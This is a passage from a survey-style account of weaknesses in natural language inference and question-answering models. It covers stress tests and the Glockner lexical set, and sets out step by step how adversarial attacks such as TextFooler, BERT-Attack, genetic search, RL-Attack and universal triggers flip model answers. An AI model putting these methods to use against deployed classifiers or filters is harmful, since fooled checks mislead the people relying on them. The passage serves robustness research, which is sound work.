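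where the last factor is 1 or 0 and *λ* sets the size of the bonus. When the model compares matched words, it also receives the five numbers themselves, so it can learn that antonyms tend to mean contradiction. Finally, related words get more weight when the model combines all the comparisons into one decision.

KIM's additions to ESIM raised accuracy on the SNLI test set only from 88.0% to 88.6%. With about 4,000 training examples, they raised it from 62.4% to 72.6%. With the full training set, only the addition to the comparison stage still made a significant difference.

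KIM beats ESIM by almost 18 points on the new test set, which suggests that it makes good use of WordNet. Its gain on SNLI is small, probably because the SNLI test set seldom depends on a fact about words that the training data doesn't already supply. One exception is the pair "An African person standing in a wheat field" and "A person standing in a corn field". ESIM labeled it entailment, while KIM, which had the information that wheat and corn are both cereals, labeled it contradiction.

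Glockner and colleagues also tested a rule without learning, which looks up the original word and its replacement in WordNet and ignores the rest of the sentence. It predicts entailment if the replacement is a synonym or a broader term, neutral if it is a narrower term, and contradiction if it is an antonym or a close member of the same category. The rule scored 85.8%, higher than any of the neural models. It had the advantage of being told which word had changed, and WordNet had also supplied some of the antonyms in the test set. Still, its score confirms that most of the items require little more than one fact about two words.

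Access to the relevant fact was not always enough for a model to answer correctly. KIM, which was given a dictionary, got only 5.0% of the 60 planet pairs right, while the rule got all of them. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (2019) found that BERT-based models did well without a dictionary, clearly outscoring KIM.

### A test made mostly of contradictions

Of the 8,193 pairs, 7,164 are contradictions, 982 are entailments and 47 are neutral. A program that answered "contradiction" every time would score

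$$\frac{7164}{8193} \approx 87.4\%$$

which beats KIM, the WordNet rule and all three ordinary models. Glockner and colleagues acknowledge the skew in a footnote. They say that the set is unsuitable for training and should not be anyone's main test of NLI, and they recommend it only alongside the original SNLI test. *SherLIiC* (2019), which introduced a later benchmark of lexical inference, makes the same criticism.

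The models clearly weren't just guessing "contradiction", so the skew doesn't invalidate the results. One of the 14 categories, synonyms, consists mainly of entailments, and subtracting it from the totals gives the accuracy on the other 13.

| Accuracy (%) | 894 synonym pairs | 7,299 other pairs, nearly all contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 97.5 | 46.3 |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.1 | 59.3 |
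| ESIM | 99.7 | 61.4 |
| KIM | 92.1 | 82.4 |

A program that always gave the same answer would score almost perfectly in one column and almost zero in the other. The three ordinary models lean towards "entailment". Glockner and colleagues doubt that these models recognize synonyms at all, and think they answer "entailment" because the two sentences are nearly identical. KIM does reasonably well in both columns, which is better evidence of lexical knowledge than its total score.

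A low score on this set is therefore a fairly clear sign that the model overlooks contradictions between sentences that differ by only one word. A high score means little without checking the model's results on the synonym pairs, because a model biased towards "contradiction" could reach it without knowing any of the words. The 47 neutral pairs are too few to tell whether a model can recognize when the new sentence neither follows from the original nor contradicts it.

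### Swapping two words

Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018), in *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, tested ESIM, Decomposable Attention and a simpler conditional encoder, which encodes the hypothesis conditioned on the premise. They searched SNLI's training set for items where the premise contained one of two related words and the hypothesis contained the other, then swapped the two words, so they introduced no new ones.

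Swapping antonyms between the two sentences leaves the label the same. "A soccer game occurring at sunset" contradicts "A basketball game is occurring at sunrise", and still does after "sunset" and "sunrise" are swapped. But swapping a word with its hypernym may change the label. "A little girl hugs her brother on a footbridge in a forest" entails "A pair of siblings are on a bridge". After the swap, the first sentence mentions only a bridge, which may not be a footbridge, so the label becomes neutral. Some entailments would survive such a swap, particularly between paraphrases, and *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference* (2019) raises this problem about swapping tests in general. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues relabeled the swapped hypernym items by hand.

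| Accuracy (%) | ESIM | Decomposable Attention | Conditional encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym items, original | 97.0 | 94.6 | 82.0 |
| Antonym items, words exchanged | 93.3 | 94.6 | 73.2 |
| Hypernym items, original | 89.8 | 81.9 | 82.8 |
| Hypernym items, words exchanged | 64.8 | 69.1 | 54.3 |
| Only those exchanged hypernym items whose label changed | 31.5 | 50.9 | 27.1 |

ESIM and Decomposable Attention look robust on the exchanged antonyms, but so would a model that ignored the exchange, because the correct label stays the same. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues call this failure to respond to the exchange insensitivity, also known as overstability. It becomes visible when the exchange changes the correct label, as it did for about 42% of the exchanged hypernym items. On those items, ESIM and the conditional encoder did worse than random guessing among the three labels.

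They found the same when they replaced one antonym with a word closely related to the other. "An elderly woman sitting on a bench" contradicts "A young mother sits down", but is neutral towards "An aged mother sits down". In one version of this experiment, 294 items changed label, and ESIM got 131 of them wrong. In 100 of those errors, it repeated its answer to the original item.

Another influence was polarity, the label that a word pair most often has in training. In 89% of the exchanged antonym items, the pair usually meant contradiction, so a model could get those items right just by predicting the pair's usual label. Consistent with this, Decomposable Attention got 98% of the items right when the antonyms had occurred in the same order in training, but only 20 of the 40 in which that order was new. Training on "sunset" followed by "sunrise" had not taught it about the reverse order.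 Forty items is a small sample, but the result is close to what Glockner and colleagues found for ESIM on unseen pairs.

The models did no worse on new hypernym pairs. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues suggest that embeddings carry information about broader and narrower categories but much less about opposites, which would fit the low scores on words with similar embeddings in Glockner's set. They could not explain why ESIM's score fell from 77.1% to 57.6% when they swapped the hypernym pair in a premise and hypothesis that were otherwise identical. The drop was larger than any of their factors accounts for.

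### Stress tests

The experiments so far concern a few relations between words. For *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), Naik, Ravichander and colleagues instead read 100 errors by a leading MultiNLI model and sorted them by apparent cause. In 29 errors the model seemed to have relied on how many words the sentences shared, 13 involved words like "not", 12 required knowledge of the world, and 26 had no obvious cause. They then wrote programs to produce large numbers of test items for six of the weaknesses, and called the results stress tests, after the engineering practice of running a system beyond its normal load. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to find weaknesses in NLI data and models, credits them with bringing the term into the field.

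Three of the tests append a tautology, a statement that is always true. Adding "and true is true" to a hypothesis doesn't change whether the premise entails it, contradicts it, or does neither. The antonym test replaces a noun or adjective with its opposite from WordNet. The number test takes sentences from algebra problems, such as "Tim has 350 pounds of cement in 100, 50, and 25 pound bags", and changes a figure or adds "more than" or "less than". The spelling test swaps two neighboring letters in one word of the hypothesis, or replaces a letter with one beside it on the keyboard.

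Naik and colleagues tested six models that encode each sentence separately. The averages below are unweighted means. Where the test distinguishes genres, they cover only the genres in the training data.

| Test | Edit | Average accuracy (%) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered MultiNLI | none | 70.5 | 63.5–74.2 |
| Spelling | one misspelled word in the hypothesis | 61.6 | 51.1–68.3 |
| Word overlap | "and true is true" after the hypothesis | 53.3 | 47.2–58.3 |
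| Length | "and true is true" five times after the premise | 52.8 | 48.0–63.7 |
| Negation | "and false is not true" after the hypothesis | 47.2 | 39.5–52.4 |
| Numbers | a changed or qualified quantity | 28.7 | 21.2–31.3 |
| Antonyms | one word replaced by its opposite | 16.2 | 6.3–36.4 |

Models score so low on the antonym test because the two sentences are otherwise identical. About 86% of their errors are wrong "entailment" answers, the same tendency that appears on Glockner's set. The antonym test is even more skewed than that set, since every item is labeled "contradiction" and a model that always gave that answer would score 100%. Its labels are also less reliable, because nobody checked each item. At least two of three annotators agreed with the label for 86 of 100 sampled items.

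Training data mattered here too. Naik and colleagues compared antonym items that two of the models both got right with items that both got wrong. Of the antonym pairs in the items both got right, 89.8% had appeared in a contradiction example in the training data, compared with 57.2% of those in the items both got wrong.

The name "word overlap" is confusing, because the tautology lowers the share of words that the sentences have in common. High overlap had pushed models towards "entailment", but the lower overlap here led them to answer "neutral" more often. For the model that coped best with the added words, wrong "neutral" answers rose from 33% of all errors on the ordinary data to 85% on this test.

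Naik and colleagues expected the word "not" in their negation test to cause wrong "contradiction" answers, because crowdworkers often used negation when they wrote contradictions. Those errors did not increase, but wrong "neutral" answers did, so the added text probably caused more errors than the word "not" in it. Scores were lower than on the overlap test, but these scores are weak evidence that the models have trouble with negation.

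Tautologies affect people's judgments somewhat too. Annotators matched the expected label for 91% of the items in the overlap test and 85% in the length test. Naik and colleagues consider this close to the agreement on ordinary MultiNLI, and it is far above the models' accuracy.

They also tried to fix the weakness by adding the tautology "and false is not true" to a copy of every training example and retraining two models. A simple recurrent network then scored 68.9% on the negation test, close to its score on unaltered text. When they changed the tautology to "green is not red", its score fell to 49.0%, because it had learned to ignore only the phrase it had trained on. The other model, the Residual-Stacked-Encoder, improved only from 39.5% to 49.3% on the phrase it had trained on, and its accuracy on unaltered text fell from 74.2% to 66.6%.

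Small differences between scores on any of these sets may be due to chance. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained each of several models ten times, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI barely changed, but on the number test the best and worst runs of the same kind of model differed by as much as 10 points. Adjusted for the sizes of the two sets, ESIM's scores varied almost four times as much on Glockner's set as on MultiNLI.

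Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to how similar the items are. When a program builds thousands of items from a few patterns, a small change in the trained model can flip many answers together, so 8,000 of them provide less information than 8,000 independent items would. An unlucky seed is unlikely to explain a drop of more than 30 points, like Decomposable Attention's, but it could easily explain the half-point difference between InferSent and HBMP.

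## How do programs find the words that flip a model's answer?

Glockner and colleagues chose their replacement words in advance, so they could find only the weaknesses they had thought to test. From 2018 on, other researchers wrote programs that try out words on the model to find those that change its answer. AddAny had already searched this way, but it added gibberish to a paragraph. The newer programs replace words within a sentence and are meant to preserve its meaning.

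Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, state the task as two conditions. If *F* is the model and *X* the original text, the program needs an edited text *X′* for which

$$F(X') \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(X', X) \ge \epsilon$$

An attack must change the model's answer while keeping a measure of how similar the original and edited texts are in meaning and grammar at or above a minimum *ε*. Checking one edited text is easy, but there are far too many to check them all. SNLI hypotheses average about eight words. If each word had 50 possible replacements and could also stay as it is, there would be 51⁸ versions, or about 46 trillion. An attack can try only a few dozen or a few hundred of them, so its success depends heavily on how it chooses which to try.

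### The four parts of an attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, the paper that introduced the library of that name, divide every attack into four parts:

- The goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded. For NLI, any wrong label usually counts, but an attacker can also insist on a particular one.
- The transformation produces edited versions of a text, for example by swapping a word for one with a similar embedding.
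- The constraints rule out unsuitable versions. They may limit the number of changed words, require the same part of speech or set a minimum similarity between the sentences.
- The search method determines which of the remaining versions to try on the model, and in what order.

They sorted 16 published attacks this way and found that many share parts. Half use the same search method, which ranks the words of a text by importance and then changes them one at a time. A researcher can therefore replace one part and keep the others, for instance by giving an NLI attack a new goal function so that it works on translation systems.

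The division also helps readers interpret published results. An attack's success rate depends on all four parts, so looser constraints can make the attack look stronger even if the search is no better and the model is no weaker.

### TextFooler, step by step

TextFooler is the attack that Jin and colleagues built. It has black-box access and reads the model's confidence in each label as well as the label itself. For NLI, it edits the hypothesis in four steps:

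1. Rank the words. The program deletes each word in turn and records how much confidence the model loses in the right label *Y*. The importance of a word *w* is

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

   where $X_{\setminus w}$ is the text without that word. If the deletion alone changes the label, the score also includes the confidence that the new label gained. The program then drops stop words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to spoil the grammar.

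2. Collect candidates for the most important word. These are its nearest neighbors in embedding space, at most 50, with a cosine similarity above 0.7. In ordinary embeddings, "fifth" and "sixth" are neighbors, so TextFooler uses a set that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together.

3. Filter the candidates. Each must have the same part of speech as the original word. The program also puts each candidate into the sentence and compares the old and new sentences using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into a list of numbers. It drops any candidate that makes the sentences too dissimilar.

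4. Try the remaining candidates on the model. If any of them change the label, the program picks the one whose sentence is most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and returns to step 2 with the next word on the list.

This kind of search is called greedy, because it takes the best option at each step and never goes back on an earlier choice.

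Take the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors". Suppose that a model labels the pair an entailment with 92% confidence. (All the confidences in this example are invented.)

| Deleted word | Confidence in entailment | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| there | 91% | 1 |
| are | 90% | 2 |
| animals | 58% | 34 |
| outdoors | 71% | 21 |

"There" and "are" are stop words, so the program starts with "animals". Suppose its neighbors are "creatures", "beasts", "brutes" and "zoological". The part-of-speech filter removes "zoological", and the similarity filter removes "brutes". The model's confidence in entailment is 74% with "creatures" and 55% with "beasts", so the program keeps "beasts". Entailment is still the most likely label, so the program moves on to "outdoors".

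There the program has two candidates left after filtering. The model gives "There are beasts outside" 44% for entailment and 47% for neutral, and it gives "There are beasts alfresco" 30% and 61%. Both change the label. The program picks "outside" because that sentence is closer to the original, although "alfresco" lowers the entailment probability more. The premise still entails "There are beasts outside", so this is a valid adversarial example. The program used nine queries: one for the original pair, four for the deletions and four for the candidates.

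On 1,000 items from the SNLI test set, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0%. TextFooler changed an average of 18.5% of the words, or one or two per hypothesis, and needed about 60 queries per item. ESIM's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 5.1% and InferSent's from 84.3% to 3.5%, so BERT's higher accuracy on the original items gave it almost no protection.

Jin and colleagues also removed parts of the attack to see what each contributed. When the program picked words at random instead of ranking them, and changed the same share of words as before, BERT's accuracy on SNLI was still 59.2%. Most of the attack's effect therefore comes from how it chooses which words to change, although random choices still lowered BERT's accuracy by 30 points.

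Removing the sentence-similarity filter made almost no difference, with accuracy falling to 3.6% instead of 4.0%. Jin and colleagues note that the encoder is not very sensitive to changes of meaning in sentences this short. For NLI, then, the attack relies mainly on its list of neighbors to preserve meaning. The paper says the filter compares each new version with the original sentence, but the pseudocode compares it with the version before the latest swap, so small shifts in meaning could add up. Two very similar sentences can also have different labels. In Jin and colleagues' example, "kid" becomes "girl", which the premise may not support.

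### Evolving a population of edits

A greedy search can get stuck because it never reconsiders a swap, and the best first swap may not belong to the best pair. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, had earlier used a genetic algorithm, which keeps many edited versions at once and combines them.

Their program starts with 60 edited copies of the hypothesis. To make each copy, it picks a word at random, favoring words that have many close neighbors. It finds the word's eight nearest neighbors in the same kind of adjusted embeddings and keeps the four that a language model rates as the best fit for the context. It then replaces the original word with whichever of the four gives the wrong label the highest probability.

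If none of the copies fools the model, the program produces a new generation. It draws pairs of copies, favoring those that brought the model closer to the wrong label. It makes a child from each pair by taking each word at random from one parent or the other, then replaces one more word in the child. It also keeps the best copy of the old generation unchanged. The program stops after 20 generations or if it would have to change more than 25% of the words.

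The genetic search can combine two edits that each help a little into one new candidate text. It fooled a sentiment classifier on 97% of movie reviews, while a greedy search with the same word replacements fooled it on 52%. On SNLI, the genetic attack succeeded on 70% of 500 items that the model had answered correctly, and changed 23% of the words. In one item, the premise was "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line" and the hypothesis was "A runner wants to head for the finish line". Replacing "runner" with "racer" in the hypothesis changed the model's answer from "entailment" with 86% confidence to "contradiction" with 43% confidence.

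Jin and colleagues compare the genetic attack's 70% success rate with TextFooler's 95.8% against InferSent. The comparison is probably unfair, because their figures for the genetic attack are identical to those that Alzantot and colleagues had published for a different and simpler model. That earlier test also limited how many words could be changed and set a harder goal, because the attack had to turn entailments into contradictions or the reverse, and "neutral" did not count as a success.

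Genetic search is slow because every generation requires many queries. The search often repeats sentences, so Morris and colleagues made the attack five times faster just by storing the model's earlier answers. Genetic search is still used, for example in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026).

*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes a related method for an attacker who sees only the predicted label and so can't tell whether a failed edit came close. The program therefore starts with a text that already fools the model. To find one, it picks 30% of the words at random and swaps them for random synonyms until the label changes. It then restores original words as long as the label stays wrong, and improves the result with a population-based search.

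### Letting a language model suggest the words

A word's neighbors in embedding space are the same in every sentence, so they often don't fit the context. TextFooler turned "One man shows the ransom money to the other" into "One man testify the ransom money to the other", because "testify" is close to another sense of "show". *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) took its candidate replacements from BERT instead. BERT was trained to predict hidden words, so its predictions can suit a particular context.

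BERT-Attack ranks words much as TextFooler does, but it masks each word instead of deleting it. To find replacements, it gives BERT the whole unmasked sentence and takes the words BERT predicts as most likely at each position. Leaving the original word visible keeps the suggestions closer to its meaning. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. Skipping the mask also saves time, because BERT produces the candidates for every position in one pass.

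A word that fits the context may not mean the same as the original, and BERT doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms. Li and colleagues used a dictionary to remove antonyms when they attacked sentiment classifiers, but they mention no such step for NLI. In one of their NLI examples, the premise is "Some rooms have balconies" and the hypothesis is "All of the rooms have balconies off of them". Replacing "Some" with "Many" changed the model's answer from "contradiction" to "neutral".

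They ran their attack on BERT models trained for each dataset and compared it with TextFooler and the genetic attack. The figures below are for edits to the hypothesis. "Matched" items come from the genres in MultiNLI's training data, and "mismatched" items come from the other genres.

| Dataset and accuracy before the attack | Attack | Accuracy after (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
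| SNLI, 89.4% | TextFooler | 4.0 | 18.5 | 60 |
| | BERT-Attack | 7.4 | 12.4 | 16 |
| | Genetic | 14.7 | 20.8 | 613 |
| MultiNLI matched, 85.1% | TextFooler | 9.6 | 15.2 | 78 |
| | BERT-Attack | 7.9 | 8.8 | 19 |
| | Genetic | 21.8 | 18.2 | 692 |
| MultiNLI mismatched, 82.1% | TextFooler | 8.3 | 14.6 | 86 |
| | BERT-Attack | 7.0 | 8.0 | 24 |
| | Genetic | 20.9 | 19.0 | 737 |

BERT-Attack does about as much damage as TextFooler with fewer changed words and roughly a quarter of the queries. The genetic attack needs the most queries and does the least damage, but the three attacks also differ in their candidate replacements and constraints, so the table doesn't show which search method is best. Sentences of eight to twelve words also have few combinations of edits for a more elaborate search to find.

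Premises were harder to attack than hypotheses, although they are about twice as long and so offer more words to change. On SNLI, editing the premise cut BERT's accuracy to 16.1% with BERT-Attack and to 20.8% with TextFooler, which had to change a third of the premise's words.

Li and colleagues also varied the order in which their program attacks words. On matched MultiNLI items, BERT's accuracy was 7.9% when the program began with the most important word, 20.2% with a random order and 27.2% when it began with the least important, so BERT got most items wrong even with the worst order. Unlike in Jin and colleagues' experiment, the program could make up for a bad order by changing more words. It changed 15.0% of them when it began with the least important and 8.8% when it began with the most important.

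The edited examples often fool other models too. Jin and colleagues took SNLI examples that had fooled one of their three models and tried them on the other two, which classified between 49% and 68% correctly. Li and colleagues found accuracy between 43% and 60% in a similar test on MultiNLI. An attacker who can't query a system many times could therefore prepare examples using their own model and expect many of them to work.

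### Training the attacker

TextFooler and BERT-Attack propose the same candidates whatever model they attack, and use the model's answers only to choose among them. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains the part that proposes candidates. It also starts from BERT, but adjusts about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters by reinforcement learning. During training, the attacker replaces words or symbols at random positions and earns a reward equal to the drop in the target model's confidence in the right label. Replacements that earn a high reward become more likely. The attack then proceeds much as in the earlier methods, with up to three changes to a hypothesis and 40 candidates for each change.

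| Accuracy of BERT after the attack (%) | Untrained attacker | Trained attacker | Queries per item, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 5.73 | 2.03 | 13 |
| MultiNLI matched | 3.00 | 0.90 | 15 |
| MultiNLI mismatched | 2.10 | 0.80 | 16 |

The trained attacker reduced the classifiers' accuracy to about 2% or less, using fewer than 20 queries on average, not counting training queries. But the untrained version had already reduced accuracy to between 2% and 6%, so training explains only a small part of the drop. Weak constraints may explain much of the rest. The method allows a second reward for preserving meaning, but the NLI experiments gave it a weight of zero, and no constraint required the result to be grammatical. In the paper's example, the attacker replaced the full stop at the end of "Bin Ladin's agenda stood out among those people." with the letter "g", and the model's answer changed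 from "entailment" at 92% to "neutral" at 58%. A person would see a typo, so this is a fair test of robustness to typos but a poor test of whether the model recognizes synonyms.

Attackers who see only the model's predicted label can do similar damage if they can query the model more often. Chen and colleagues list four such attacks that each cut BERT's accuracy on SNLI to 1.3% with 1,000 queries per item.

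### Edits that work on many inputs

All of these programs start a new search for every sentence. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) looked for reusable edits. According to Jin and colleagues, the method paraphrases sentences by back-translation (translating a sentence into another language and back), then extracts general rewriting rules from the paraphrases. One such rule might change every "What is" to "What's". If a rule changes many of a model's answers, the model's developers have found a systematic fault. Jin and colleagues report that human judges rated examples made by these rules above examples written by people.

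A rule still needs a sentence that contains the right words. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, removed that limit with universal triggers, which add words instead of rewriting them. The search for a trigger $t_{adv}$ looks for the sequence with the lowest average loss

$$\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde y,\, f(t_{adv};\, t))\big]$$

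where *t* is an input from the dataset, *ỹ* is the wrong answer that the attacker wants, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model *f* gives that answer confidently.

### Estimating the effect of a swap from gradients

Testing every word in a large vocabulary on thousands of inputs would take a very long time. Wallace and colleagues avoided most of this work with a shortcut from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), a white-box attack that at first swapped single characters. In one of its examples, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item changed a classifier's label from "World" at 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" at 95%.

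HotFlip represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the character. Swapping character *a* for *b* moves the 1 from one position to another. The gradient contains one number for each position, which estimates how the loss *J* would respond to a small change there. The estimated effect of the whole swap is therefore the difference between two of these numbers:

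$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

The program computes the gradient once and can then estimate the effect of every possible swap by subtraction, whereas a black-box attacker has to query the model for each one. These estimates are imprecise because the gradient is reliable only for tiny changes, and a swap is a larger change.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried replacing whole words, on a sentiment classifier. They required each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word and a cosine similarity to it above 0.8, and they didn't allow changes to stop words. With at most two swaps per text, they found only 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the texts the classifier had got right. The model and task differ from those in the NLI experiments, but the result suggests how much an attack's success depends on its constraints.

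For triggers, Wallace and colleagues wrote the same estimate in terms of word embeddings. If *e* is the embedding of the current trigger word, the best replacement is the word in the vocabulary *V* whose embedding *e′* gives the lowest value of

$$\min_{e' \in V} \; (e' - e)^{\mathsf T} \, \nabla_{e} \mathcal{L}$$

where the gradient $\nabla_e \mathcal{L}$ is an average over a batch of inputs. Because of this averaging, the search favors words that help on many inputs over words that help greatly on one.

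In an invented example with two-number embeddings, the current word is "the", with embedding (0.1, 0.3), and the average gradient is (2, −1).

- For "nobody", at (−0.4, 0.5), the difference from "the" is (−0.5, 0.2). The estimated change in loss is 2 × (−0.5) + (−1) × 0.2 = −1.2.
- For "dog", at (0.3, 0.2), the difference is (0.2, −0.1), and the estimated change is 2 × 0.2 + (−1) × (−0.1) = 0.5.

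The program would rank "nobody" higher because it should make the wrong answer more likely. In practice, the program starts with a trigger that repeats the word "the". For each position, it takes the best 20 or 40 candidates and measures their actual loss on the batch before keeping any. It repeats this search with new batches until the trigger stops improving.

### One word against SNLI

For SNLI, Wallace and colleagues added a single word before the hypothesis. They searched for the word using the averaged gradients of ESIM and Decomposable Attention, then tested transfer on a third model not used in the search, a version of Decomposable Attention with ELMo's context-dependent word representations. The table gives accuracy before the attack and average accuracy over the five best triggers for each label.

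| Correct label | Some of the triggers | ESIM (%) | Decomposable Attention (%) | With ELMo, not used in the search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | nobody, sad, championship | 89.5 → 0.8 | 89.5 → 0.5 | 90.9 → 0.6 |
| Neutral | nobody, sleeps, nothing | 84.6 → 3.8 | 79.7 → 16.0 | 83.0 → 19.0 |
| Contradiction | joyously, talented, inspiring | 86.3 → 78.3 | 84.8 → 66.6 | 85.2 → 65.8 |

Decomposable Attention labeled 99.4% of the entailment items "contradiction" with "nobody" in front. The triggers transferred well to the model with ELMo, whose accuracy fell about as far as the ordinary model's on every label. AddAny, which fits each word sequence to one paragraph and one model, had transferred much less well. A trigger has to exploit a pattern in a model's behavior across thousands of inputs, and models trained on the same data are more likely to share such a pattern.

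### Planting an answer in SQuAD paragraphs

For SQuAD, the attackers chose a wrong answer for each type of question, such as "new york" for "where" questions, and searched for about eight words to put around it. They put the resulting string in front of the paragraph. One string for "where" questions contains "where new york may area where they". They counted an attack as a success only if the model gave exactly the planted answer.

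The search for triggers used a BiDAF model. The triggers were then tested on three other models: QANet, which has a different design, and two versions of BiDAF that represent words differently.

| Success rate (%) | Planted answer alone, BiDAF | Full trigger, BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with character input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6 | 31.6 | 14.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 |
| Who | 13.8 | 48.3 | 21.9 | 4.2 | 15.4 |
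| When | 28.6 | 44.0 | 20.8 | 31.4 | 18.0 |
| Where | 16.9 | 46.7 | 9.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 |

Triggers transferred much less consistently between models on question answering than on SNLI, and some of their success came mostly from the planted answer. On "when" questions, the planted answer "january 2014" fooled QANet 19.2% of the time by itself and 20.8% with the full trigger. Wallace and colleagues repeated the search with two BiDAF models at once, which should make triggers less specific to either model. The search produced the same "why" trigger as before, but the new triggers for other question types had higher success rates on the other models in seven of nine cases. Deleting some of a trigger's words sometimes helped as well. A shortened "why" trigger succeeded on 72.9% of the questions against the version of BiDAF with ELMo.

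The words around the planted answer matter more than the answer itself. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" and leaving the rest of the trigger unchanged raised the success rate on BiDAF slightly, from 46.7% to 49.2%. The researchers also cut every question down to its question word, so that "When was the battle?" became "When?". The triggers then worked every time on "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of the time on "why" questions. So the trigger seems to work because it resembles text that would contain an answer of the right type, and the rest of the question sometimes keeps the model from choosing the planted answer.

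Anyone can copy a finished trigger, but strings like these are easy to spot. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) produced triggers that fooled models and still looked natural to human readers. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), which attacks sentiment classifiers, notes that simple checks can detect ungrammatical triggers and also looks for more natural ones.

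### Why contradictions held up

Triggers lowered accuracy much less on items whose correct label was "contradiction". In *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, Verma and Agarwal (2024) tested whether this was also true of ELECTRA-small, a newer model with the same architecture as BERT but a different training method. They used ESIM to find triggers, then tried them on ELECTRA without using ELECTRA's gradients. For comparison, they also put random words in front of the hypotheses.

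| ELECTRA-small's accuracy (%) | No added word | Random word | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.2 | 71.2 | 25.8 |
| Neutral | 86.7 | 84.0 | 25.8 |
| Contradiction | 91.1 | 91.6 | 83.6 |

The pattern is the same, though the triggers affected ELECTRA less on entailment items than they had affected the older models. Random words, used as a control, lowered the model's score on entailment items by 19 points, so the search doesn't account for all of the drop there.

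Verma and Agarwal suggest that contradictions contain more words that signal their label, so one added word can't outweigh them. They count 312 occurrences of the five words that most strongly signal contradiction, compared with 128 for the top five neutral words and 57 for the top five entailment words. If these counts come from all of SNLI, the words are far too rare to protect most of its contradictions.

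Wallace and colleagues instead suspect that models answer "entailment" when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger can't increase that overlap because the words that would do so differ for each premise, which would make it hard to push a model towards "entailment". ELECTRA's errors fit this explanation. With triggers in front, it labeled 15.8% of the contradictions "neutral" and only 0.6% "entailment".

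The task itself may also be part of the reason. A hypothesis that contradicts the premise will usually still contradict it after someone adds a word. Adding a word to an entailed hypothesis is more likely to break the entailment, since a word like "championship" or "sad" may add something the premise doesn't support. Some of the answers counted as errors on entailment items could therefore be sensible readings of a strange sentence.

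## Why did models with high test scores fail?

Researchers have offered three explanations for why models that scored well on SNLI, MultiNLI and SQuAD failed on altered examples. Some blame patterns in the datasets that reveal the label. Others blame the training objective, which rewards a correct answer regardless of how the model reaches it. Still others think the models lack facts about words, such as that Peru and Mexico are different countries.

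### Guessing the label from the hypothesis alone

An NLI label describes how two sentences relate, so a program given only the hypothesis should do no better than one that always outputs the most common label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) tested this with fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses only the words and pairs of neighboring words in a text. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) ran the same kind of test with a version of InferSent that takes only the hypothesis as input.

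| Accuracy (%) | Most common label | fastText, hypothesis only | InferSent, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI matched | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MultiNLI mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

Poliak and colleagues trained models on only the hypotheses from ten datasets. On six of them, the models did better than always guessing the most common label. The relative gain was largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two of the ten in which people had written hypotheses to fit a given label.

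A good score without the premise doesn't always mean the data is bad. On a dataset about the properties of people and things, one program scored 86.6% without seeing the premise, while always choosing the most common label would score 65.4%. The program did better partly because it had learned that experts are sentient and campaigns are not, which is knowledge about the world, although it lets a program answer without inferring anything from the premise.

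### How "nobody" came to signal contradiction

SNLI's crowdworkers had to write a contradiction for every caption. When a caption described people doing something, the quickest way was to write that nobody was doing it or that the people were asleep. Poliak and colleagues counted words in SNLI hypotheses and found that all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" were in contradictions. Three of the ten leading contradiction words were about sleeping. "Cat" was also on the list, probably because many of the photos show dogs.

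Workers also often wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a reason or purpose, and entailed ones by replacing a specific word with a general one. Gururangan and colleagues trace some of this to SNLI's instructions, where the sample hypotheses for a sentence about two dogs use both methods. "Animal" and "outdoors", which resemble the wording of the sample entailment, are among the five words most closely tied to the entailment label. Patterns like these, which let a model guess labels without doing the task, are called annotation artifacts.

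To measure how closely a word is tied to a label, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

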